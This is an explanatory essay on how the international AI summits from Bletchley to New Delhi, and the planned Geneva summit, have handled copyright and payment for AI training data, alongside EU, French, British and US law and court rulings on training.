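# Should International AI Summits Take Up Copyright and Payment for Training Data?

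## The AI summits and the dispute over training data

The AI summits are international meetings that governments host to discuss artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025 and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will hold the next in Geneva in June 2027. At each meeting, the host invites participating states to endorse a non-binding declaration.

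Training data is the text, images, sound and video from which an AI model learns. Much of it belongs to rightsholders, who include authors, performers, publishers and record labels. Before the Paris summit, 38 creators' and publishers' organisations set out what they wanted in the five principles of the Culture and Innovation charter. They would like governments and AI companies to accept something similar. Whether a summit is a sensible place to ask for this depends partly on copyright law and partly on what summits can persuade governments and companies to do.

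### How training copies works

A generative model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The developer runs examples through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a May 2025 report by the U.S. Copyright Office, illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. Training raises the probability that the model will predict "people" after the words "there are few", then does the same for the next word, and so on through the book and a vast number of others. The developer of the image model Stable Diffusion told the Office that it had used two billion image-caption pairs. Rightsify, a music company, said a commercially viable music model needs at least about a million songs.

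Developers copy works well before training begins. They download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them into smaller sets, and each step produces a new copy. To train a model, they copy the finished dataset onto faster storage. During training, the computer holds works, or large parts of them, in memory while it processes them in batches. Most of those who wrote to the Copyright Office either agreed that collecting and preparing data involves copying in the legal sense or did not dispute it. Deleting the files afterwards does not change whether making them counts as copying.

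It is less clear whether the short-lived copies in memory count legally. One US appeals court found no legally relevant copy where a buffer held pieces of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds, but another found one where software stayed in memory long enough for a technician to examine it. The question may matter little, since the developer has already made so many durable copies.

The main disagreement is over whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, pointed out that the Stable Diffusion weights take up 4 gigabytes and the training images around 80,000 gigabytes, so the model cannot contain them all. But some models do reproduce particular works. An image model prompted only with the name "Ann Graham Lotz" returned a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training data, so the weights must have contained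 that portrait in some form. The Office says that copying the weights can infringe copyright only where the model has memorised substantial protected expression. This question hardly affects the rest of the dispute, because a novelist can object to the downloading of a novel for training even if the model never repeats a line of it.

In US law, several steps in building a model may infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence (permission, usually for payment) or a defence. The main defence is fair use, under which courts decide case by case whether unlicensed copying is lawful. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025), the Office's position is that fair use probably covers some training, that harm to creators' markets weighs against a finding of fair use, and that voluntary licensing is preferable to new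 legislation. Some other countries instead have a text-and-data-mining exception, which lets people copy works for automated analysis without asking, sometimes on conditions. Copyright is also territorial, meaning that each country's law governs only acts done there. A developer that downloads works in one country and trains a model in another may need permission for the first step but not the second, which is one reason rightsholders look for an international forum.

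### Permission, transparency and payment

Campaigners tend to ask for permission, transparency and payment together, but a government can grant any one of these demands while refusing the others.

Permission means that the rightsholder can say no. The weakest form is the opt-out, a notice that a work may not be mined under a legal exception that would otherwise allow it. A photographer who posts such a notice keeps some control over the pictures but earns nothing. The photographer also has to do the objecting, and may have thousands of images on sites that other people run. A notice does little about copies that developers took before it went up. Under a stronger rule, the developer has to ask first, and silence counts as a refusal.

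Rightsholders can receive payment, which copyright lawyers call remuneration, without having a right to refuse the use of their works. Under a statutory licence, parliament allows the copying and sets a fee or a way of setting one. A photographer, for example, would be paid but could not keep her pictures out of the training data. Rightsholders can also negotiate licences individually or let a collecting society grant them on behalf of many members. In both cases they normally keep control and get paid, provided that the developer wants the works enough to negotiate.

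Transparency means that developers disclose which works they used. Disclosure alone doesn't give rights holders control or payment, but without it nobody can tell whether a developer respected an opt-out, and whoever distributes a statutory fee has to guess whose works were used.

Creators' interests diverge more than a joint charter suggests. A large publisher has reason to prefer a permission requirement, because the power to refuse lets it negotiate a price for its catalogue. A session musician with a small share in many recordings may do better from a statutory fee. Payment would not satisfy an illustrator who wants no part in AI. A summit text that calls for "respect for intellectual property" could please all of them without committing its signatories to meet any of their demands.

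### How the summits work

The series has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat, so the host decides most of what happens. For the 2027 summit in Geneva, the Swiss government has chosen two priorities, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): AI as a driver of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for trustworthy and responsible AI. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the themes and recruit participants, and it ruled out sponsor influence on the agenda or the political results. Neither priority mentions copyright, though the second could cover it. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, and Switzerland also wants to press for developing countries to have a part in AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

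Earlier hosts used the same freedom to widen the subject. The Bletchley Park meeting was an "AI Safety Summit" about severe risks from the most capable models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that six months later the Seoul Declaration put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. France renamed the event an "Action Summit" and added culture, the future of work, and AI that uses less energy. India's "Impact Summit" focused on health care, education and access to the technology. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that some policymakers saw it as a further step from governance to commerce, and that it often felt like a trade fair. The wider agenda made room for copyright, which would have looked out of place at Bletchley, but also meant that copyright had to compete with many more subjects.

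Many kinds of organisation attend the summits, but governments write the declarations. According to Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, the Seoul meeting drew representatives of 20 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations, as well as universities, civil groups and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Creative Commons, a non-profit invited to the Paris summit, spoke on a panel about governance there, but wrote in *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact* that groups like it do not "hold the pen" on declarations. The governments that endorse the declarations vary from summit to summit. China endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts but not the Seoul one, while the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris text. The United States and China were both among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

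### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at Seoul, are the most that any summit has obtained from AI companies. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has no paragraph on copyright or training data. On safety, each company undertook to publish a framework before the Paris summit, to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. By comparison, the companies that signed up at New Delhi made two promises that could not force them to give up a product. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people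 use their systems and to test them better in under-represented languages.

Because the Seoul pledge came with a deadline and a document to produce, outsiders could check it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a civil-society tracker that assessed the sixteen original signatories after the deadline in February 2025. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The count had improved by December 2025, when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies, ten of them from the original sixteen. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no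 framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats all eight, including every Chinese signatory, as having broken their pledge.

Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories have both, and so have a written counterpart to the strongest sentence in the Seoul text: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

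GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic, one of the six, had promised since 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework", and removed the pause clause. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach, given "the evolving state of the science", if they publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons, but it is unclear whether competition counts as a development in the science.

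Companies have also fallen short on voluntary commitments made outside Seoul. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* relays a report that three of them had not done so by the following April. Outside the summits, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Six of the Seoul signatories went on to sign a White House accord on 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*. That accord is also voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super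 Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The record can also be read more favourably. GovAI, a research institute, says company safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a voluntary practice did become law. It is uncertain how much the Seoul summit contributed, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted frameworks before it, and the summit spread the practice to other companies. A similar agreement on training data could face a further problem if it copied the Seoul paragraph on transparency. That paragraph excuses companies from disclosures that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, and a developer could well argue that a list of its training data would do so.

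### Four ways of "taking up" copyright

A summit could take up copyright in at least four ways, which differ in who has to agree and what a rightsholder would end up with.

The host could hold a panel without anyone else's consent. It would not change anyone's obligations, but it would put creators in front of ministers and company executives for an hour.

The declaration could instead mention copyright. Every state whose endorsement the host wants would then have to accept the wording, which would probably be vague if their laws conflict. A mention would create no enforceable right, but campaigners could quote it to a government that signed.

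A voluntary charter for companies, modelled on the Seoul summit commitments, would avoid the need for states to reconcile their laws. Companies could commit to disclosing their training data, respecting opt-outs, or paying for the data they use. Outsiders could check whether companies disclosed by a set date, as they did with similar promises after Seoul, but it would be much harder to judge whether payment was "fair". The companies with the most to lose could also decline to sign.

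The last possibility is for states to commit to legislating or opening negotiations. Only this could lead to rights that are enforceable against developers who never volunteered. The nearest precedent is again from Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU agreed on an ambition to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the law firm Freshfields. That was a plan for joint work in a field where few countries had any law to defend, whereas they all have copyright law.

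Whether summits should take up copyright may therefore depend on which of these is meant. Someone could reasonably want a panel and a company charter at Geneva but think a promise to legislate belongs elsewhere.

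## What the Paris and New Delhi summits did about copyright

On 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened, Szczepanski (2025) reported in *Culture at the IA summit*, on the French news site Electron Libre, that the organisers had planned a charter on AI developers' respect for copyright but had dropped it. They kept a very short round table on creation, with a vague title and no announced speakers. According to the same report, an adviser to President Emmanuel Macron thought the subject too "Franco-French", meaning that it interested few people outside France. That opinion may explain why the organisers dropped the charter, but this is an inference.

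The French government was divided on the matter. Before the summit, its Ministry of Culture announced that France would raise literary and artistic property internationally. Szczepanski describes the ministry as an ally of the cultural sector, which had fought for a place at the summit and for commitments from the heads of state and companies attending.

### What creators asked for

French artists made their case in an open letter, which the writers' society SGDL published as *Sommet de l'intelligence artificielle : la tribune des auteurs et des artistes*. Six organisations launched it, including Sacem, which collects royalties for songwriters. The artists welcomed the summit and said they did not want a fruitless fight with AI companies. Their central principle was that training generative AI on artists' work without consent was an unacceptable attack on that work. They also complained that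 developers paid them nothing and that AI output was starting to replace them. They asked those attending the summit to find "just and lasting" solutions, but proposed no particular rule.

The 38 international organisations were more specific. They published their Culture and Innovation charter on 7 February, a date that comes from the French independent record producers' association, in UPFI's *Sommet de l'IA : concilier innovation et propriété intellectuelle* (2025). The full text, in SAA's *International charter on ‘Culture and Innovation’* (2025), has five principles:

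1. AI providers must respect fundamental rights, including copyright, in particular by "diligently seeking and respecting the express wishes of rightsholders".
2. Rightsholders should get full transparency about which of their works developers used for training.
3. Operators of AI models should be encouraged to seek licences, negotiated with rightsholders.
4. Rightsholders should receive appropriate and fair remuneration.
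5. There should be effective sanctions for non-compliance.

The first principle is less demanding than it looks, because a developer that searched carefully for opt-outs and obeyed them could claim to respect "express wishes" even if it treated everyone else's silence as consent. The third principle only encourages licensing, and in the English version operators "seek" licences, while in the French they conclude them. The organisations were firmer in the statement they issued with the charter, printed in *Plus que des mots, des actes* (2025) by SNEP, the French record industry's trade body. They declared that no AI could be ethical ("humanist" in the English version) without rightsholders' authorisation. They summed up their position as transparency, authorisation and remuneration, which left out sanctions. Sanctions were the one demand that only governments could meet, since a voluntary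 pledge like the one at Seoul carries no penalty.

The organisations presented their requests as a reaffirmation of what governments had already accepted. Their charter opens by quoting texts including the OECD's recommendation on AI, a UN General Assembly text and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The quoted passages encourage "appropriate safeguards" for intellectual property and, in places, transparency. None mentions sanctions or payment to rightsholders, so the requests on those two points were new.

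The list of signatories is good evidence against the adviser's description. It includes CISAC, a confederation of 227 authors' societies in 116 countries, and IFPI, which represents more than 8,000 record companies. Musicians' and actors' unions signed, as did cinema operators, voice actors, literary translators and the European Federation of Journalists. STM, whose members publish roughly 60% of English-language journal articles, also signed. But more than half of the 38 signatories are European bodies, so the adviser could have defended the milder claim that the campaign was strongest in Europe.

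Rachida Dati, the culture minister, took up the adviser's phrase on 8 February, when she opened a weekend of cultural events before the summit. In a speech published by the French Ministry of Culture, she said respect for copyright was "not a Franco-French debate" but a transnational question that had reached Hollywood. She promised a round table at which heads of state, technology companies, researchers, artists and the media would go beyond speeches and act. She also announced a national consultation on a market for training data that respects copyright, but no charter. The ministry later described the consultation as a continuation of the summit's dialogue.

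That day a France 24 correspondent reported, in *Paris AI summit*, that a copyright charter was one of the hoped-for results of the summit and that it had "zero signatories" from large technology or AI companies. The correspondent seems to have conflated the charter that the organisers had planned with the statement that the 38 organisations had just published. Those organisations represented creators and publishers and called on states to join them, so the absence of OpenAI or Google from the signatories is unsurprising. Nor does that absence show that companies lobbied against a charter. They may have done so, and they had a motive, but France 24 reported no meeting, letter or request from a company. The correspondent did point to a tension within the summit between attracting investment to France and defending what the country believes in.

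### Macron's interview and the round table

On Sunday 9 February, Macron gave a television interview broadcast on France 2 and the Indian channel Firstpost (France Alumni, *The challenges of AI*, 2025). According to Szczepanski (*Copyright : IA Summit falls short of existing international agreements*, 2025), he twice refused to talk about copyright and artists' rights. The next evening, in his speech closing the summit's first day, he said in one sentence that France would go on defending copyright and related rights (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). The speech was mainly about €109 billion of investment, data centres and nuclear electricity.

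These two episodes are compatible. Macron introduced the sentence by speaking of "a model which is ours", so he may have seen copyright as something for France and Europe to protect at home rather than negotiate with the rest of the world. That would fit the adviser's view, though Macron did not put it that way himself.

The round table took place on the morning of 10 February under the title "Creating a Virtuous Circle between AI, Creation & Information". The French Ministry of Culture names five speakers: Alar Karis, the president of Estonia; Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia University; the film director Nabil Ayouch; Pierre Louette, who runs the newspaper group Les Echos–Le Parisien; and Andrejs Vasiļjevs, co-founder and head of the machine-translation company Tilde. *AI Summit* (Szczepanski, 2025) reported that only Karis, Ginsburg and Ayouch had confirmed by late in the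 previous week, and that Louette joined the night before the event.

Two days later Szczepanski wrote that the round table had gone ahead "without the developers". This is literally wrong, since Tilde develops language technology and Szczepanski's own earlier article lists Vasiļjevs among the speakers. It is right if "developers" means the companies behind the large general-purpose models, since none of them is on the ministry's list. That list may be incomplete, because the ministry introduces its five names with "among them". Still, it includes only one head of state and one technology company, although Dati had promised more than one of each.

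The event was also less forceful than Dati's promise of action implied. The ministry says the event sought a shared view of the issues rather than a purely regulatory approach, and that participants described their work and exchanged good practice. Ginsburg seems to have made the sharpest legal point, that developers who pay for some content cannot claim a right to take other works for free. In the United States, such deals are also relevant to fair use because they are evidence that a market for training data exists.

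Art was highly visible at the summit. *Sommet IA : la culture au second plan* (2025), Pillaudin's report for the art newspaper Le Quotidien de l'Art, describes some 1,500 guests talking beneath enormous screens showing AI-made works. After the round table, the culture ministry announced a fund to assess threats to heritage sites from war, natural disasters and climate change, with $750,000 from Microsoft over four years. Pillaudin calls this the ministry's first attempt at a concrete announcement. About 400 metres away, some thirty researchers, journalists, screenwriters, performers and translators met at a counter-summit and warned that cultural industries were being rushed into adopting AI.

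### One clause in the Paris statement

The final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), issued by 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, mentions intellectual property once. It calls for a "global reflection" on AI governance that would cover safety, sustainable development, innovation, international law, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, and "protection of consumers and of intellectual property rights".

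This commitment is very weak. The signatories agreed that somebody should consider the subject, along with many others, but did not say who or by when. The clause does not mention copyright, training, licences or payment. Intellectual property is also broader than copyright and usually includes trade secrets, so a developer that refused to disclose its training data could cite the same words as a novelist who wanted to see what the data contained.

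The signatories of the Paris statement set out six priorities, from access to AI to its effects on work and the environment, but did not include intellectual property. They said a summit had discussed energy for the first time, and they welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. They also recognised a need for better shared knowledge about jobs and referred to a network of observatories. Compared with these measures, a similar body for training data, or even a request for a study, would have been a modest result.

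The clause was already in *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that the General Secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent to national delegations on 7 February. The 38 organisations published their charter that same day, so the charter cannot have produced the clause, although their earlier lobbying might have. The charter did not lead to stronger wording either. Before the final version, negotiators replaced a sentence about mapping AI governance in the same paragraph but left the words on intellectual property unchanged. It is unknown whether anyone asked them to change those words.

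The organisations said the Paris summit was mentioning intellectual property "for the first time", but ministers had already mentioned it at the Seoul summit. Governments had left it out of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The closest leaders came in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) was a call for a "virtuous cycle" between human creativity and AI. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), however, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU recognised that governments should consider legal frameworks that include "copyright and other intellectual property protections". They also undertook to help small firms, universities and individuals get access to AI resources while "respecting and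 safeguarding intellectual property rights".

The claim is partly defensible. *Paris 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025), from the literary translators' federation CEATL, words it as "for the first time at this level", and the Seoul text that mentioned copyright came from ministers, not heads of state or government. Still, the Seoul ministers, who included those of the United States and Britain, used the word copyright and connected it to what governments do. Paris included China and Brazil, which had not joined the Seoul ministerial statement, but its wording was vaguer.

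### How publishers reacted

The International Publishers Association had signed the charter. Its secretary general, José Borghino, welcomed the clause and said that intellectual property should become "a core tenet" of work on AI.

Maria Pallante, chief executive of the Association of American Publishers, was less enthusiastic. In an update to the heads of American publishing houses, reported by Publishers Weekly, she described a "mixed read-out" from French colleagues. She praised the session on copyright and was pleased that the statement mentioned intellectual property as a matter for global reflection, but said the signatories had not made it a priority or referred to the charter. She added that the most pressing questions for American publishers were largely before the US courts, and that licensing deals were giving publishers and authors both control and money.

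Szczepanski judged that the governments had given copyright "lip service" and added nothing to the Hiroshima code. That seems fair, since the code, as quoted in the charter, at least encourages developers to adopt safeguards for copyrighted content.

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement. The British government cited concerns about national security and a lack of clarity on global governance. The nearest thing to an American explanation is Vice President J.D. Vance's warning in a speech to the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Publishers Weekly quotes the warning but does not present it as the reason for the refusal. Vance might well consider rules on training data excessive, but neither country is on record as objecting to the clause on intellectual property.

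### New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit a year later, creators had a much friendlier host, at least in public. Ashwini Vaishnaw dealt with the film industry as India's minister for information and broadcasting, and was also in charge of AI policy as minister for electronics and information technology. On 16 February 2026, the summit's opening day, he appeared with Charles Rivkin, the head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios. The association described their conversation in *At Global Impact Summit, Rivkin Champions Creator-Centered AI Policy* (2026). According to the Millennium Post, the association presented the session with Vaishnaw's broadcasting ministry, the business federation FICCI and the campaign group Creative First.

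Vaishnaw told the audience that the problems between AI and copyright were very complex and that "at this summit, we are looking to build some sort of consensus on this". Creative First also quotes him as saying that growth would be significant if creators could use their skills and protect their copyrights. Telecom Live interpreted his remarks to mean that India wanted a worldwide agreement, in *India seeks global consensus on AI, IP & copyright protection*.

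Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Global Tech-Legal AI Framework* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw also raised the question of fair compensation, because developers train their models on books, films, journals and other digital content. It adds that the government was exploring "techno-legal" solutions. On 17 February he told BestMediaInfo (2026) that there had to be "a fair distribution of the revenue" that comes from the work of conventional media. India was also considering its own royalty scheme. Macron had not spoken so directly about payment in his Paris speech.

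The declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) produced on 19 February does not mention copyright, intellectual property, creators or payment for training data. The closest it comes is a reference to "respecting national laws" in a passage about wider access to AI resources.

The declaration has seven themes, and under each one governments recognise or take note of at least one voluntary initiative, such as a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions and a set of principles for retraining workers. Lack of space cannot explain the omission, because a voluntary framework on training data would have fit this format, and governments could have taken note of it without changing any law.

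It is unclear from Vaishnaw's remarks whether India proposed such a framework. His officials may have drafted a sentence on copyright that another government struck out, or they may have left the subject out from the start to gather more endorsements. He may have meant only that the summit would help people agree eventually. According to at least one report, the reluctance at Paris came from the president's own circle. For New Delhi, the only evidence is the difference between what the minister said on Monday and what the governments endorsed on Thursday.

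The two countries that had stayed out at Paris endorsed the declaration. Some counts put the number of endorsers at 88, but the copy on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 89: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

| Text | Wording on copyright or intellectual property | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
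| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Both, across two paragraphs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Intellectual property, in one clause | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are weak evidence that intellectual property drives the United States and Britain away. Both countries accepted more explicit language in the Seoul ministerial statement. However, both had changed governments by the time of the Paris summit, so their consent in 2024 is a poor guide to what they would accept now. The New Delhi text also differs from the Paris one in many other ways, and repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary and non-binding.

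### The agenda for Geneva

In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a press release of 12 August 2026, the Swiss government gives the summit the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and says it wants partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that will outlast the event. Two days later, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications added in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the summit's two priorities should stay open enough to take in new developments. Neither document mentions copyright, creators or training data.

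The office also announced "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations in the months before the summit, open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website. Taking part in the series may be more useful to rightsholders than a place on a panel in June. At Paris, the 38 organisations published their charter three days before the opening. EU governments already had a draft statement by then, and the words the organisations wanted to strengthen did not change.

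## Why governments disagree about paying for training data

In the European Union, developers may copy works for training unless the rightsholder has objected. In the United States, judges decide case by case whether such copying is legal. Britain requires a licence for most commercial training done there but has considered dropping that rule. India's commerce ministry has proposed making developers pay while taking away rightsholders' power to refuse. A summit declaration requiring permission or payment would therefore be compatible with only some of these systems.

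### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that mine for profit, but applies only to works the developer can lawfully access. Rightsholders can opt out of Article 4, and for online material they must do so with a machine-readable notice. Neither article entitles rightsholders to payment.

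The directive predates ChatGPT by three years, and many rightsholders argue that legislators never meant Article 4 to cover generative AI. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on this. One of its advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026), gave an opinion on 3 November in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the first generative AI case to reach the court. A Hungarian publisher had sued Google over news articles that it said the Gemini chatbot had used. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. But he added that the exception generally permits training on protected works.

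Szpunar attached two limits, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protections, and they must obey opt-outs. He accepts robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors to a website, as a valid way to opt out. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use might count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

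The opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. Szpunar also describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional. If the court agrees with him, European authors who have not opted out will have little chance of being paid for the use of their work in training. Newspapers may have a better chance of payment when a chatbot fetches their articles to answer questions. Szpunar thinks the provider may infringe the publisher's rights if it bypassed a paywall, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original.

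Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission can fine companies that don't, but the Act gives authors no right to compensation.

Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the copyright policy to models trained anywhere in the world, so that developers cannot gain an advantage by training where the rules are looser. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that the legal scholar João Pedro Quintais thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity, because copyright is territorial. A recital also cannot create a legal duty by itself. The Commission may therefore be able to ask an American developer how it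 treats European opt-outs, but it is doubtful whether a European author could sue over copying done in America.

### France's proposed presumption

Before the Paris summit, France's culture minister announced a consultation between developers and rightsholders. It began in June 2025 and ended that autumn without an agreement on licensing or payment. In December, senators led by Laure Darcos proposed a bill to address the narrower problem that authors usually cannot prove a developer used their work.

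Under the bill's single article, a court in a civil case would presume that a developer had used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. For instance, a novelist might show that a chatbot could summarise an obscure chapter of their novel in detail. The developer would then have to prove that it had not used the book.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. The National Assembly was due to consider it on 19 November, when the Socialist group controlled the agenda. Two days before, the bill had slipped to seventh place on the list, and it was unclear what a proposed compromise amendment would contain (Burnod, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). Deputies ran out of time before they got to it (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026). The Assembly has neither passed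 nor rejected the bill.

The French AI company Mistral and the trade body Afnum campaigned against the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). The opinion column *Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026) argues that developers would have to prove a negative, which is impossible, and that French companies would suffer most. The first objection seems overstated, since a developer that keeps its training data can check whether a particular novel is in it. The objection is stronger for a company that has deleted its datasets, or whose data contains long quotations from a book but not the book itself. *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that industry groups also warned that some models might leave France, but named none.

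The bill would achieve less than either side suggests. It concerns whether a developer used a work, which may be lawful under the EU directive. A novelist who benefited from the presumption would still need to show that she had opted out, or that the developer had taken her book from an illegal source.

That is one reason French rightsholders look to Brussels. On 19 November, the day before twelve member states were due to make a request at EU level, rightsholders' representatives were pressing President Macron, the prime minister and the culture minister to support a European initiative, according to Burnod (2026) in *IA et droit d'auteur*. This suggests that they were unsure of French support. Collecting societies can also license works to AI companies without a new law. France's supervisory commission for these societies has recommended that seven of them, including Sacem, agree on common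 principles for their first such licences, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?*.

### Britain's unfinished reform

British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for commercial mining close to the EU's Article 4, with an opt-out for rights holders and some transparency requirements. The consultation ran until 25 February 2025, so it was still open during the Paris summit. British ministers could hardly have endorsed a rule requiring permission there while proposing to weaken that rule at home.

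Creators opposed the plan fiercely. Of those who answered through the government's online survey, 88% wanted licences required in all cases and 3% supported the government's preferred option. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures measure how well creators organised rather than what the public thinks. The dispute then moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which originally had little to do with copyright. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would have forced developers to disclose the works they used. Elton John and Paul McCartney publicly supported them. The Lords voted for versions of the amendments several times, and the Commons removed them each time.

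The bill became law in June 2025 without a disclosure duty. As a concession, ministers had to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. When the report came out in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would not change copyright law until it was confident a reform would work. The old rule survives mainly because the government could not find support for its replacement.

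### Fair use in the American courts

American judges weigh four factors in deciding whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in favor of AI companies, but for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was highly transformative and a fair use, and that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought. He also held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta only because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books. He thought that training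 would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing books.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Alsup had already found the training itself lawful, so the money compensates authors for pirated downloads. On his reasoning, a developer that bought one copy of each book would owe their authors nothing more. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), which reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026, is therefore misleading when it presents the settlement as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material.

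On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, and the developer lost. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many of them based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. The court held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. ROSS argued that its users never saw them. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, this argument failed because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so using them to train a model did not give the copying a new purpose. ROSS could have based the memos on the judgments themselves, which are free to use, but found the headnotes easier.

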